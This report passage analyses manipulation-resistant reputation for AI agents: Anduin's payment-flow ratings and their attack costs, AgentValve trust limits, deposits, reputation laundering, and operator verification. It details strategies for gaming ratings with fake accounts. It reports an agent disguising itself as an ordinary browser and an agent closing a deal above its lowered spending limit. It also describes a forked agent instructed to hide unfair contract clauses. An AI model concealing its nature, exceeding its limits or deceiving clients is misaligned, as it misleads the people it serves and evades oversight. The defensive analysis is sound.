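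Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, point out that this standard is very strict, because a formula fails if fake accounts can ever improve anyone's rank. A formula that fails may still make cheating too expensive to be worthwhile.

Some formulas that aren't symmetric do meet the standard. They score a stranger from one party's point of view, starting with accounts that this party already trusts. The copied network then gets no score, because no trusted account is connected to it. Hopcroft and Sheldon apply the idea to web pages. PageRank, an early measure of a page's importance, models a reader who clicks links at random and sometimes jumps to a random page. Two pages that link only to each other keep the reader going back and forth, which can triple or quadruple a page's score. Hopcroft and Sheldon instead measure how likely the reader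 is to reach the page before the next jump, which the page's own links can't change. If every jump also leads to a page on a fixed list of trusted pages, an attacker gains nothing by adding fake pages.

### How Anduin follows the money

AI agents that pay through x402 leave a public record of whom they trusted with money. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers 66 million of these payments, which 162,882 buyers made to 50,390 providers between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. The researchers work for Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most of these payments. Circle benefits if buying from strangers seems safe to agents, but because the payments are public, others can repeat the calculations.

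Anduin rates providers that a buyer has never used. It starts with providers the buyer has paid recently, finds their other customers, and looks at where else those customers spend money. A provider gets a rating only if this search reaches it.

For example, a buyer's agent has paid a weather-data service $4 and now needs a translator. Another customer has paid the weather service $3 and a translation service $5. The translation service gets a rating of $3, the smallest of the three amounts. If several paths lead to the same provider, Anduin treats each amount as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the maximum flow, which is the most that could pass through all the pipes together.

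A fraudster who runs a worthless translation service can create a fake customer and have it pay the service $1,000. The money comes back to the fraudster, so this costs only the network fee, which averages 1.7 cents. But if the fake customer has paid the weather service only one cent, the worthless service gets a rating of one cent. For the worthless service to match its rival's $3, the fake customer has to pay the weather service $3, which the weather service keeps. Using 300 fake customers who pay one cent each doesn't help, because they still have to spend $3 between them, and their payments to the two services add about $10 in fees.

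Ramji and colleagues prove that this holds however many accounts an attacker creates. Every path to a fake provider passes through a payment from a fake customer to an honest provider. The flow can't exceed the total of those payments, so the fake provider's rating can't exceed what the attacker has paid honest providers.

Plain maximum flow is hard to manipulate but not very good at choosing between providers. A rating can't exceed what the buyer has spent, and for 78% of buyers several providers tied. Ramji and colleagues tried two looser versions. In their example, a buyer has paid one provider $4. One co-customer has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to the candidate, and another has paid $1 to each. Plain maximum flow gives the candidate $4. A summed version counts the two co-customers separately and gives it $4 + $1 = $5. An amplified version multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of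 co-customers, which allows a flow of $8. The limit on what fake accounts can add applies to all three versions.

### Simulated attacks

To test accuracy, Ramji and colleagues tried to predict which new provider each buyer would pay next, using payments from the 90 days to 21 June 2026. They could do this for only 813 of the 136,646 buyers, because few buyers came back within 30 days and even fewer tried a provider that was new to them and already had at least two customers. These 813 buyers had an average of 381 providers to choose from.

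To test resistance to attack, they added a fake provider and calculated the least its owner would have to spend to reach a given rank on the lists of all 813 buyers, who had spent $41,331 in total.

| Rule for ranking providers | Buyers whose next new provider came first | Cost of first place on every list | Cost of a place in every top 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
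| Spending by co-customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of co-customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified version predicts about as well as counting co-customers, the method behind many "customers also bought" lists, but taking first place costs an attacker 23 times as much. Ranking by total customers makes first place very expensive because the most popular provider has a huge lead. But an attacker can reach the top 25 for $310, and the ranking poorly predicts what a particular buyer wants.

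Attacking the amplified version costs 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in 90 days, so a fake provider would have to capture a fifth of their spending over the same period to break even. A fraudster could break even with a smaller share by targeting the buyers who spend the most. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and first place on that buyer's list costs $291, or 2.3% of the spending. The top 79 buyers accounted for 91% of the money spent, and first place on all their lists costs $5,490, or 14.6% of what they spent.

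Counting payments predicts trust slightly better than dollar amounts do in the amplified version, but a fake customer can then make many tiny payments for little more than the cost of the fees. Counting the different days on which a customer paid a provider works best, putting the right provider first for 25.5% of buyers. Ramji and colleagues left this measure out of the attack tests because they couldn't put a price on waiting a day. The price may be little more than the daily fees, since many accounts can wait at once.

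### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't own any provider that the buyer already pays. But an attacker can become one of those providers by selling the buyer something cheap and useful and serving them well a few times. Payments from fake customers to that provider then return to the attacker.

If the buyer has paid the fraudster's provider $5, each fake customer can pay $5 to that provider and $5 to a second one that the fraudster also owns. In the summed and amplified versions, each fake customer adds $5 to the second provider's rating and costs 3.4 cents in fees, so a hundred of them add $500 for $3.40. The plain version predicts worst but is the safest against this attack, because the rating can't rise by more than the $5 that the buyer paid.

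A fraudster could also repeat this attack. Anduin records that a buyer paid, but not whether the buyer was satisfied. Unless the buyer's software removes a provider after a bad purchase, the provider that cheated the buyer can help recommend the fraudster's next provider.

The proof also assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the fake provider. Ramji and colleagues argue that such a payment would reflect real service. That may be true, but a provider can serve its first customers well and cheat later ones. The early customers' payments then raise its rating at no cost to its owner.

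One attack can also promote several fake providers. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues note in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021) that maximum flow limits the score of each fake account but not the total score of many. Anduin rates each provider separately, so the $3 paid to the weather service could support ten worthless translation services as easily as one. The simulations estimated the cost of only one fake provider at a time. That estimate is too high for each additional fake, as it is when several accounts share a phone number.

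The real cost is also lower if the fraudster needs what the honest provider sells. Someone who has a use for $300 of weather data gets the rating for little more than the fees.

Finally, the accuracy figures measure how well Anduin predicts buyers' choices, not how good the providers are. About half of all buyer–provider pairs involve only one payment, so there is often no sign that the buyer was happy enough to return. New providers have no rating until a co-customer pays them, and new buyers get no ratings at all. Ramji and colleagues suggest that these buyers start from a curated list of approved providers, which would mean trusting whoever compiles it.

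### Limiting the loss instead of scoring the seller

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, propose limiting how much money agents can lose to dishonest providers. In their system, agents extend trust to each other in fixed amounts of money. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the payer to the provider, either directly or through other agents. The money goes straight to the provider, while the system sets aside the same amount of trust along the route until the payer reports how the purchase went:

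- If the payer is satisfied, the trust becomes available again, and the payer also extends new trust to the provider equal to the payment.
- If the payer reports a neutral result or misses the deadline, the trust becomes available again.
- If the payer complains, the trust along the route disappears for good.

In one example, two honest agents each extend 10 in trust to a hostile agent. The hostile agent can create fake identities that trust each other for 1,000, but any payment from an honest agent to this group has to use one of the two original links, so at most 20 can be at risk at any time. A new provider can buy its first trust by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust, so creating more identities doesn't give an attacker free trust.

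Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve with up to 10,000 fake identities on a network of 1,055 participants built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. The amount at risk didn't change, whereas it rose 10,000-fold under simpler rules that raised a provider's limit with each fake identity that vouched for it. AgentValve's result follows from the arithmetic of its design, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

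The limit also blocks many honest payments. When Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments in the Ethereum network, 44 were impossible because there wasn't enough trust between the two parties. Others failed because the system limits the length and number of routes. Half of the payments went through with the loosest route limits they tested, and only 13% with the strictest. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, every payment went through under the loosest limits. The system may work much better in a large, well-connected market, but the present market for agent services is small and sparse.

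Paying through a direct link costs roughly $0.04 to $0.21 in Ethereum fees, or 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment. A longer route costs more, and so does giving feedback. A cheaper blockchain would reduce these fees, but on Ethereum the system makes sense only for larger purchases.

AgentValve limits how much is at risk at any one time, not how much a fraudster can steal over time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the trust becomes available again and the provider can reuse it to cheat them. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to notice but ties up trust that honest agents need. Good service also raises the limit, so a provider that satisfies customers who spent $500 gains $500 of direct trust, which it could later abuse.

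Hostile buyers can also do damage by paying honest providers and then complaining. A complaint destroys trust along the whole route, so honest agents can lose several times the amount paid. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on this loss that grows with the length of the route. With routes of up to ten links, an attacker could destroy at most 9 units of trust for each unit paid. In their tests on the Ethereum network, low-capacity links limited the damage, and the highest average was 3.6 units per unit paid.

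### Money spent and money deposited

A fake customer in Anduin spends its money for good, whereas a deposit is returned unless somebody proves misconduct. At 5% interest, a one-year deposit of $300 costs a cheat an expected $255 in forfeited money and lost interest if the platform catches 80% of cheats, but only $30 if it catches 5%. Spending $300 at an honest provider costs $300 at either detection rate, less whatever the purchase is worth to the cheat. Nobody has to decide who is guilty, because the blockchain records the payment.

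Honest buyers also pay nothing extra under Anduin, because they wanted the services anyway, whereas a deposit costs honest sellers something too.

Money already spent can't deter later misconduct. A fraudster who has spent $291 to reach the top of a buyer's list doesn't lose that money by cheating the buyer, although the buyer may stop coming back. A deposit remains at risk for as long as the platform holds it. Spending is therefore better at keeping out people who want many fake identities, while a deposit is better at deterring cheating by people already on the platform, provided that the platform can recognise it.

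There is little evidence on how deposits work in practice, so the case for them still comes mostly from models. Humanity DAO, which asked newcomers for a deposit, closed after repeated attacks. Idena's locked earnings discouraged people from selling their accounts but not from renting them out. Neither example shows how often cheats lost their money or honest members lost theirs by mistake.

Two older websites show how such costs can shape behaviour, though neither holds a deposit against misconduct. Prost cites Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, where users lose one reputation point when they vote against somebody's answer. This is meant to discourage careless criticism, but the site never checks whether the vote was fair. Steemit, a social network on a blockchain, gives more weight to votes from people who hold a larger stake. This lets people buy influence, and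 bots cast many of the votes against other people's posts. If a stake gives its holder power but there is no penalty for abusing it, it can make manipulation easier for anyone with money.

### Combining signals

Each of these defences has its own gap, so Prost looks for ways to combine them, using an idea from medicine. Doctors sometimes treat an infection with several drugs at once because a germ that resists one may still be vulnerable to another. Reputation signals could work the same way if the tricks that raise one leave the attacker exposed on another.

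How well the combination works also depends on how the platform calculates the overall score. If it averages the signals, a faker can make up for a weak one by inflating the others. For example, an honest account might score 60 out of 100 on each of purchases, endorsements and age, while a faker scores 100, 90 and 5. The faker averages 65 and the honest account 60. If the platform takes the lowest score instead, the honest account gets 60 and the faker 5.

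Prost proves what taking the lowest score can achieve in a simplified model where the effects of different tricks add up. Either some mix of tricks raises every signal by more than the mix costs, or the most an attacker can gain depends on how uneven their honest scores were. Taking the lowest score helps only in the second case, because if one tool can cheaply raise all the signals, the lowest one rises with the rest.

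Combining posts, comments and reviews adds little protection because a language model can produce all three. Purchases from honest providers, a deposit and a proof of personhood are harder to fake together because they require different resources.

Combining payment-based ratings with proof of personhood and a limit like AgentValve's could close some of the ratings' gaps. In the attack through a provider that the buyer already pays, a hundred fake customers cost $3.40 in fees. If Anduin counted only customers with a proof of personhood, the fraudster would also need a hundred credentials, which would cost $3,000 at the $30 that buyers reportedly paid for a World ID. Honest agents whose operators had no such credential would also stop counting, so the ratings would cover fewer providers. The limit could contain losses from fakes that still got through.

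Prost has designed but not built a similar reputation system for scientific publishing, called MagMell. It makes identities costly to obtain, starts newcomers on probation and asks people to stake reputation when they assess someone's work. Nobody can buy or sell this reputation. When an assessment turns out to be wrong, the system destroys the stake instead of giving it to an opponent.

In simulations with invented data, scoring authors by their weakest signal lowered the rank of networks of fake identities, colluding authors and floods of generated papers once the manipulation went beyond a small scale. It also made the ranking of honest authors reflect the quality of their work less accurately. One weak signal gives an honest person a low score even if all their others are excellent, and newcomers usually have several weak ones.

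The simulations also showed a problem with staking. When someone staked reputation on a criticism of a paper, the system could rarely determine whether the criticism was right, because the evidence needed to judge it was usually unavailable.

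## Whether a track record tells you anything about an AI agent

Even if every rating of an AI agent came from a real customer, which is far from true of the ERC-8004 ratings that Xiong and colleagues studied, a buyer would still have to judge whether the agent will do its next job as well as its last. People more or less take this continuity for granted with a human seller, but an agent's operator can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the agent's name and ratings.

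Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation systems cannot work for language model agents. They compare rating an agent to giving a single credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, who has two or more distinct personality states, because quite different characters may act under the same name.

### What reputation systems assume

A reputation system informs people and also punishes. A low rating warns passengers about an Uber driver, and Uber may remove a driver whose rating falls below a threshold. Hu and colleagues list eight conditions for this to work:

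- the rated party keeps the same identity over time;
- its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour;
- it deals with other people repeatedly;
- both it and the community remember what happened;
- others can see what it does, or get reliable reports;
- losing its good name hurts it;
- a new identity is expensive;
- others learn from what happens to cheats.

Humans roughly meet these conditions because each person has one body, which lasts, can suffer and is hard to duplicate. Agents differ in four ways, one of which is that an operator can change each part of an agent's configuration separately. These parts are the model, instructions, tools, stored memory and the software that connects them. A single name may even refer to a group of agents running on different models.

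A few lines of instructions can also change an agent's persona without changing the model. Hu and colleagues cite research in which assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic. Personas can also drift unintentionally during long conversations.

An operator can also erase what an agent learns from a bad review. Using a model doesn't change its weights, the numbers set during training, so the lesson is stored only in the current conversation or in a database that the operator can edit. Hu and colleagues imagine telling an agent that it has been to jail. The agent might write remorsefully about what it did, but the lesson disappears when the operator clears the conversation.

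Finally, an operator can run thousands of copies of an agent and replace any of them in seconds. This makes the problem of disposable names, which Friedman and Resnick analysed, much worse.

Some of the eight conditions matter only for punishment. Reviews help people choose a dishwasher even though bad reviews can't deter it from breaking down. Hu and colleagues reply that goods don't change after they leave the factory and that manufacturers are liable for defects, whereas an agent can change without notice and may have nobody accountable for it. Whether an agent's record is useful therefore depends on how much its behaviour changes in practice and who is liable when it goes wrong.

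### Three ways to launder a reputation

Hu and colleagues use "laundering" for tricks that separate a reputation from the behaviour that earned it. In config-swap laundering, the operator changes the agent but keeps the name. Suppose an agent has 1,000 ratings with an average of 95, and its operator switches to a cheaper model whose work earns ratings of 50. The average won't fall below 90 until customers have left 126 of these poor ratings, so buyers who require at least 90 will keep hiring the agent until then. This can also happen without the operator intending it, because companies that host models often update them without notice.

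Clean-slate laundering is whitewashing by an agent's operator. After an agent loses a customer's money, its operator can relaunch it within minutes under a new name, with the same model and instructions.

Fork laundering is copying a trusted agent. For example, a rival could send thousands of documents to a respected contract-checking agent, train another model to give the same answers, and instruct the copy to overlook unfair clauses in one client's contracts. Customers who try the copy find it as good as the original. This is more of a threat to buyers who judge an agent by a short trial than to a ratings registry, where the copy starts with no ratings.

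An operator can also sell a well-rated identity, as ERC-8004 allows, and RNWY's *Can AI Agents Fake Identity?* (2026) calls this reputation laundering too. RNWY has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells identity tokens that can't be transferred. Its tokens wouldn't stop an owner from giving a buyer the private key to the wallet that holds them. RNWY concedes that owners could rent out their identities, but argues that an owner who rents out an identity still has a reputation to lose, unlike one who sells it.

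### How much an agent changes when its model does

The argument about replaceable parts is partly testable. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same persona, a rule-following assistant, and the same memory of three occasions when it had resisted pressure to cut corners. They asked each agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it a workplace decision with several options, and then challenged its choice. Each agent went through 96 scenarios across 12 regulated fields five times. Another model judged whether the final choice followed the rules.

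| Model | Runs in which it professed a strong commitment to the rules | Final choices that followed the rules | Change due to the persona and memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | 100% | 97.1% | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek | 100% | 94.5% | +1.2 points (within the margin of error) |
| GLM | 100% | 93.8% | −0.2 points (within the margin of error) |

Switching between Gemma and GLM changed the compliance rate by 3.3 percentage points, and switching between Gemma and DeepSeek changed it by 2.5. The 2.5-point difference is only just statistically significant, and Kang and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Switching between GLM and DeepSeek changed the rate by 0.7 points, about as much as it varied between two runs of the same model.

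These differences are small enough that a record earned with one model would have been a fair guide to the others. They look larger as failure rates, which rise from 2.9% to 6.2% with a switch from Gemma to GLM. But that is only about three more failures in 100 jobs, which customers could easily attribute to chance. Asking the agent about its commitment wouldn't help, because every model professed strong commitment every time.

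The experiment covered three models, one set of multiple-choice scenarios and one short persona. It kept the instructions the same, as an honest operator would. The results give no reason to think a good record would still predict an agent's behavior after a dishonest operator changed its instructions to make it cheat. Hu and colleagues don't expect better models to solve the problem. Agents with more stable personas would be just as easy to reconfigure and copy, and agents that learned from experience would remember their punishments but would also keep changing.

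### Whether the record can belong to the operator

If the operator's intentions matter this much, a record might be more useful if it belonged to the operator, who persists, owns things and can be sued. Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make it unprofitable to run many fake identities, but object that this replaces reputation with economic regulation and does nothing about the other three differences. Still, a deposit gives the operator a reason not to misuse the agent's replaceable parts. If somebody can prove the harm, the operator loses the money whether the cause was a new model, a new persona or a wiped memory.

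A good record can't do the same job alone, because it also increases what the operator can steal. *Tempting the Agent* models this effect. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 of its customers' money each month for a 2% fee, its operator could steal half of it, and starting again under a new name costs 100. Cheating brings in 400 after that cost, while an honest month brings in 20. To stay honest, the operator has to expect the old name to earn at least 380 more in future than a new one would, which is 19 months of fees. If the agent handled only 200 a month, its operator would gain nothing by cheating, because the 100 it could steal would only cover the cost of starting again.

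If the record attracts 10,000 a month, the immediate gain from cheating rises to 4,700. A deposit has to grow with the business to cancel that gain. In this example, it would need to be 380 at the smaller size and 4,700 at the larger, ignoring the cost of locking up the money.

Hu and colleagues accept that making operators responsible works today, when an identifiable company runs the agent. But they argue that as agents delegate work to other agents, the human at the end of a long chain may take the blame for something they barely understood or controlled. Eventually there may be no human at all, as with agents that other agents created, agents that keep running after their owners abandon them, and agents that earn money and control their own wallets. Hu and colleagues think the internet is heading this way.

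A buyer can refuse to deal with an agent if no operator is accountable for it, much as Friedman and Resnick expected people to distrust anyone without a certified identifier. This keeps such agents out of the market but doesn't make them trustworthy. Accountability is harder to establish in a long chain of agents. A buyer could insist that one operator answer for the whole chain, as a builder answers for subcontractors, but that operator may see little of what the other agents do.

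Companies have reputations even though they have no bodies and can replace all their staff. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the people behind a company, since shareholders can lose money and executives can go to prison. By the same reasoning, an agent could have a reputation as long as people behind it stand to lose something. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose companies that humans own and AI runs, which could hold property and be sued. Hu and colleagues call this proposal a constructive complement to their own argument, but say that it makes an owner liable without making the agent itself accountable to its reputation.

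### Verified operators

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make the practical case for tying every agent to a verified person or organisation. A rating system could then detect when all the praise for an agent came from one operator's identities, and ignore it.

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 agents each.

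*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper about China's national identity system for agents, points out that damage to an agent's reputation doesn't compensate the agent's victim. It calls for a reliable way, with legal safeguards, to trace an agent's action to someone the law can hold responsible.

Reid and colleagues say that the technical standards for AI agent credentials are mature, but that no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials yet. They would like an equivalent of Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates that let browsers verify websites. Companies that host agents could issue credentials to their own, but people who run agents on their own computers have no one to issue credentials to them. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it. Current systems make credentials expire quickly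 instead, which suits short tasks better than agents that run for months.

An agent's operator can sometimes be identified without a credential. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes that an authority place distinctive content where a harmful agent will read it. The agent's software then sends that content to the company hosting its model, which searches its logs from a narrow time window to find the customer's account. This method needs the company's cooperation and wouldn't work against an operator who runs a downloaded model on private computers.

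Even a verified operator may be a poor guide to an agent's quality. Someone who has ruined one company's reputation can set up another company, and an operator with an excellent translation agent may also run a bad tax adviser.

### Bots posing as agents, and agents posing as people

For now, websites often rely on whatever name a visitor's software gives. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports a case from Cequence, a company that sells protection against bots. In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from software using the name of a popular consumer AI agent. All were failed sign-in attempts by attackers testing stolen passwords in bulk. There were about one and a half times as many of these visits as Cequence counted from real agents across five industries that week.

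In the other case, a real agent hid what it was. The day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, new automated traffic appeared on a telecom company's websites, and within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The software presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. It signed in, passed the extra security checks, looked at bills and added devices to shopping carts, apparently for customers. The timing of its browser updates exposed it. When a new version came out, the company's customers took about two weeks to switch, but about 98% of this traffic switched within 48 hours, as if one operator had updated all its machines at once. The telecom company let the traffic continue under monitoring.

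Cequence benefits if websites worry about such visitors, and it presumably chose striking examples. Its *AI Agent Impersonation* also describes one attacker who posed as 32 different AI bots while hunting for credentials. *AI Bot Cosplay*, from a second vendor, Fastly, reports more than six million requests that claimed to come from AI crawlers while searching for private files. These figures don't establish how common impersonation is across the internet, but they do show that attackers find it worthwhile to pose as trusted agents, which they can do for free.

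Digital signatures would stop much of this borrowing, because only the real operator could sign in the agent's name. Reid and colleagues recommend that operators adopt such markers voluntarily. Signatures would not help with the telecom company's visitor, which never claimed to be an agent. A website can refuse unsigned agents only if it can recognise them as agents.

### What each signal is attached to

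A stake is money the operator deposits and can lose if someone proves the agent caused harm. The operator can still lose it after changing the model or persona, and dropping the agent's name doesn't help unless the deposit is returned before anyone proves the harm. A stake doesn't show whether the agent is good at its work.

An agent's age is only the age of its name. A two-year-old agent may run on a model released last week, and few agents keep the same model for two years, so a buyer learns almost nothing about the current configuration from the agent's age. If nobody has sold the name, its age is weak evidence about the operator, who has kept it going without a platform closing it. A waiting period does slow what Hu and colleagues call speed washing, in which an agent builds a record from many small jobs within hours and then exploits it in one large deal.

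A payment record is tied to a wallet. It shows that customers were willing to pay whoever controlled the wallet at the time, and repeated payments suggest that they were satisfied. The operator can change the agent's configuration without changing the record, so recent payments are better evidence of how the agent performs now than old ones. If operators had to publish the date of each change, buyers could count only the payments made since the last one.

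An in-person attestation is tied to a person, so it still holds when that person's agent changes its name. But a credential like the one behind World's AgentKit doesn't show what the person's agents run on, and because it requires an iris scan, it can't be issued to a company.

None of these signals is tied to an agent's configuration. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes identifying an agent partly by fingerprints of its model and behaviour, alongside a cryptographic identity and a record of who is liable for it. Hu and colleagues favour a similar approach, in which any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. Cryptographic proofs could confirm, without revealing trade secrets, that the configuration had not changed.

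It is hard to decide which changes to an agent should reset its track record. If every change did, an agent that stores a note after each job could never build a record. But a rule that ignored small edits to the agent's instructions could miss important ones, since one added sentence can be enough to make an agent dishonest. If someone solved this problem, an agent's record could be better evidence than a person's. Every copy of a fixed configuration starts out the same, so buyers could combine the experience of thousands of customers, as they do with dishwasher reviews.

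### Constraining agents in advance

Hu and colleagues would rather make an agent's trustworthiness irrelevant. Besides checking the configuration, they want software to monitor whether agents do what their operators declared, and to restrict or stop them automatically when they don't. Both of Cequence's cases lend this some support, since the visitors' behaviour exposed them when the names they gave did not.

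Reid and colleagues reach a similar position for agents that deal with strangers on the open internet. They advise organisations to assume that any other agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems, and to limit what their own agents can do. An organisation might require human approval for large purchases and allow time to cancel a deal. The software also needs to check spending limits at the moment of payment. In one hypothetical example, a company lets an agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, then realises this is too much and lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiations. The agent closes the deal for more than $10,000 because it checked its limit only at the start.

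Unlike a good record, such limits still work when the operator has changed the agent or was dishonest all along. A buyer who can lose at most 50 on a purchase doesn't need to know much about the seller. But monitoring requires access, and a buyer usually can't look inside a stranger's agent. Monitoring works best within one company or on a platform that can set rules for everyone.

The proposal rejects reputation but still relies partly on history. Software can detect a change in an agent's behaviour only by comparing current behaviour with earlier behaviour. Hu and colleagues mention insurance as another possible tool but note that insurers lack the statistics to price it. Those statistics would come from past losses, which are a kind of track record.

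Limits also don't help a buyer choose between agents with the same limits. Two translation agents may each be able to spend at most 50 and see only the file they are translating, yet one may translate much better than the other. A buyer who can't read the target language has little to go on except the experience of earlier customers.
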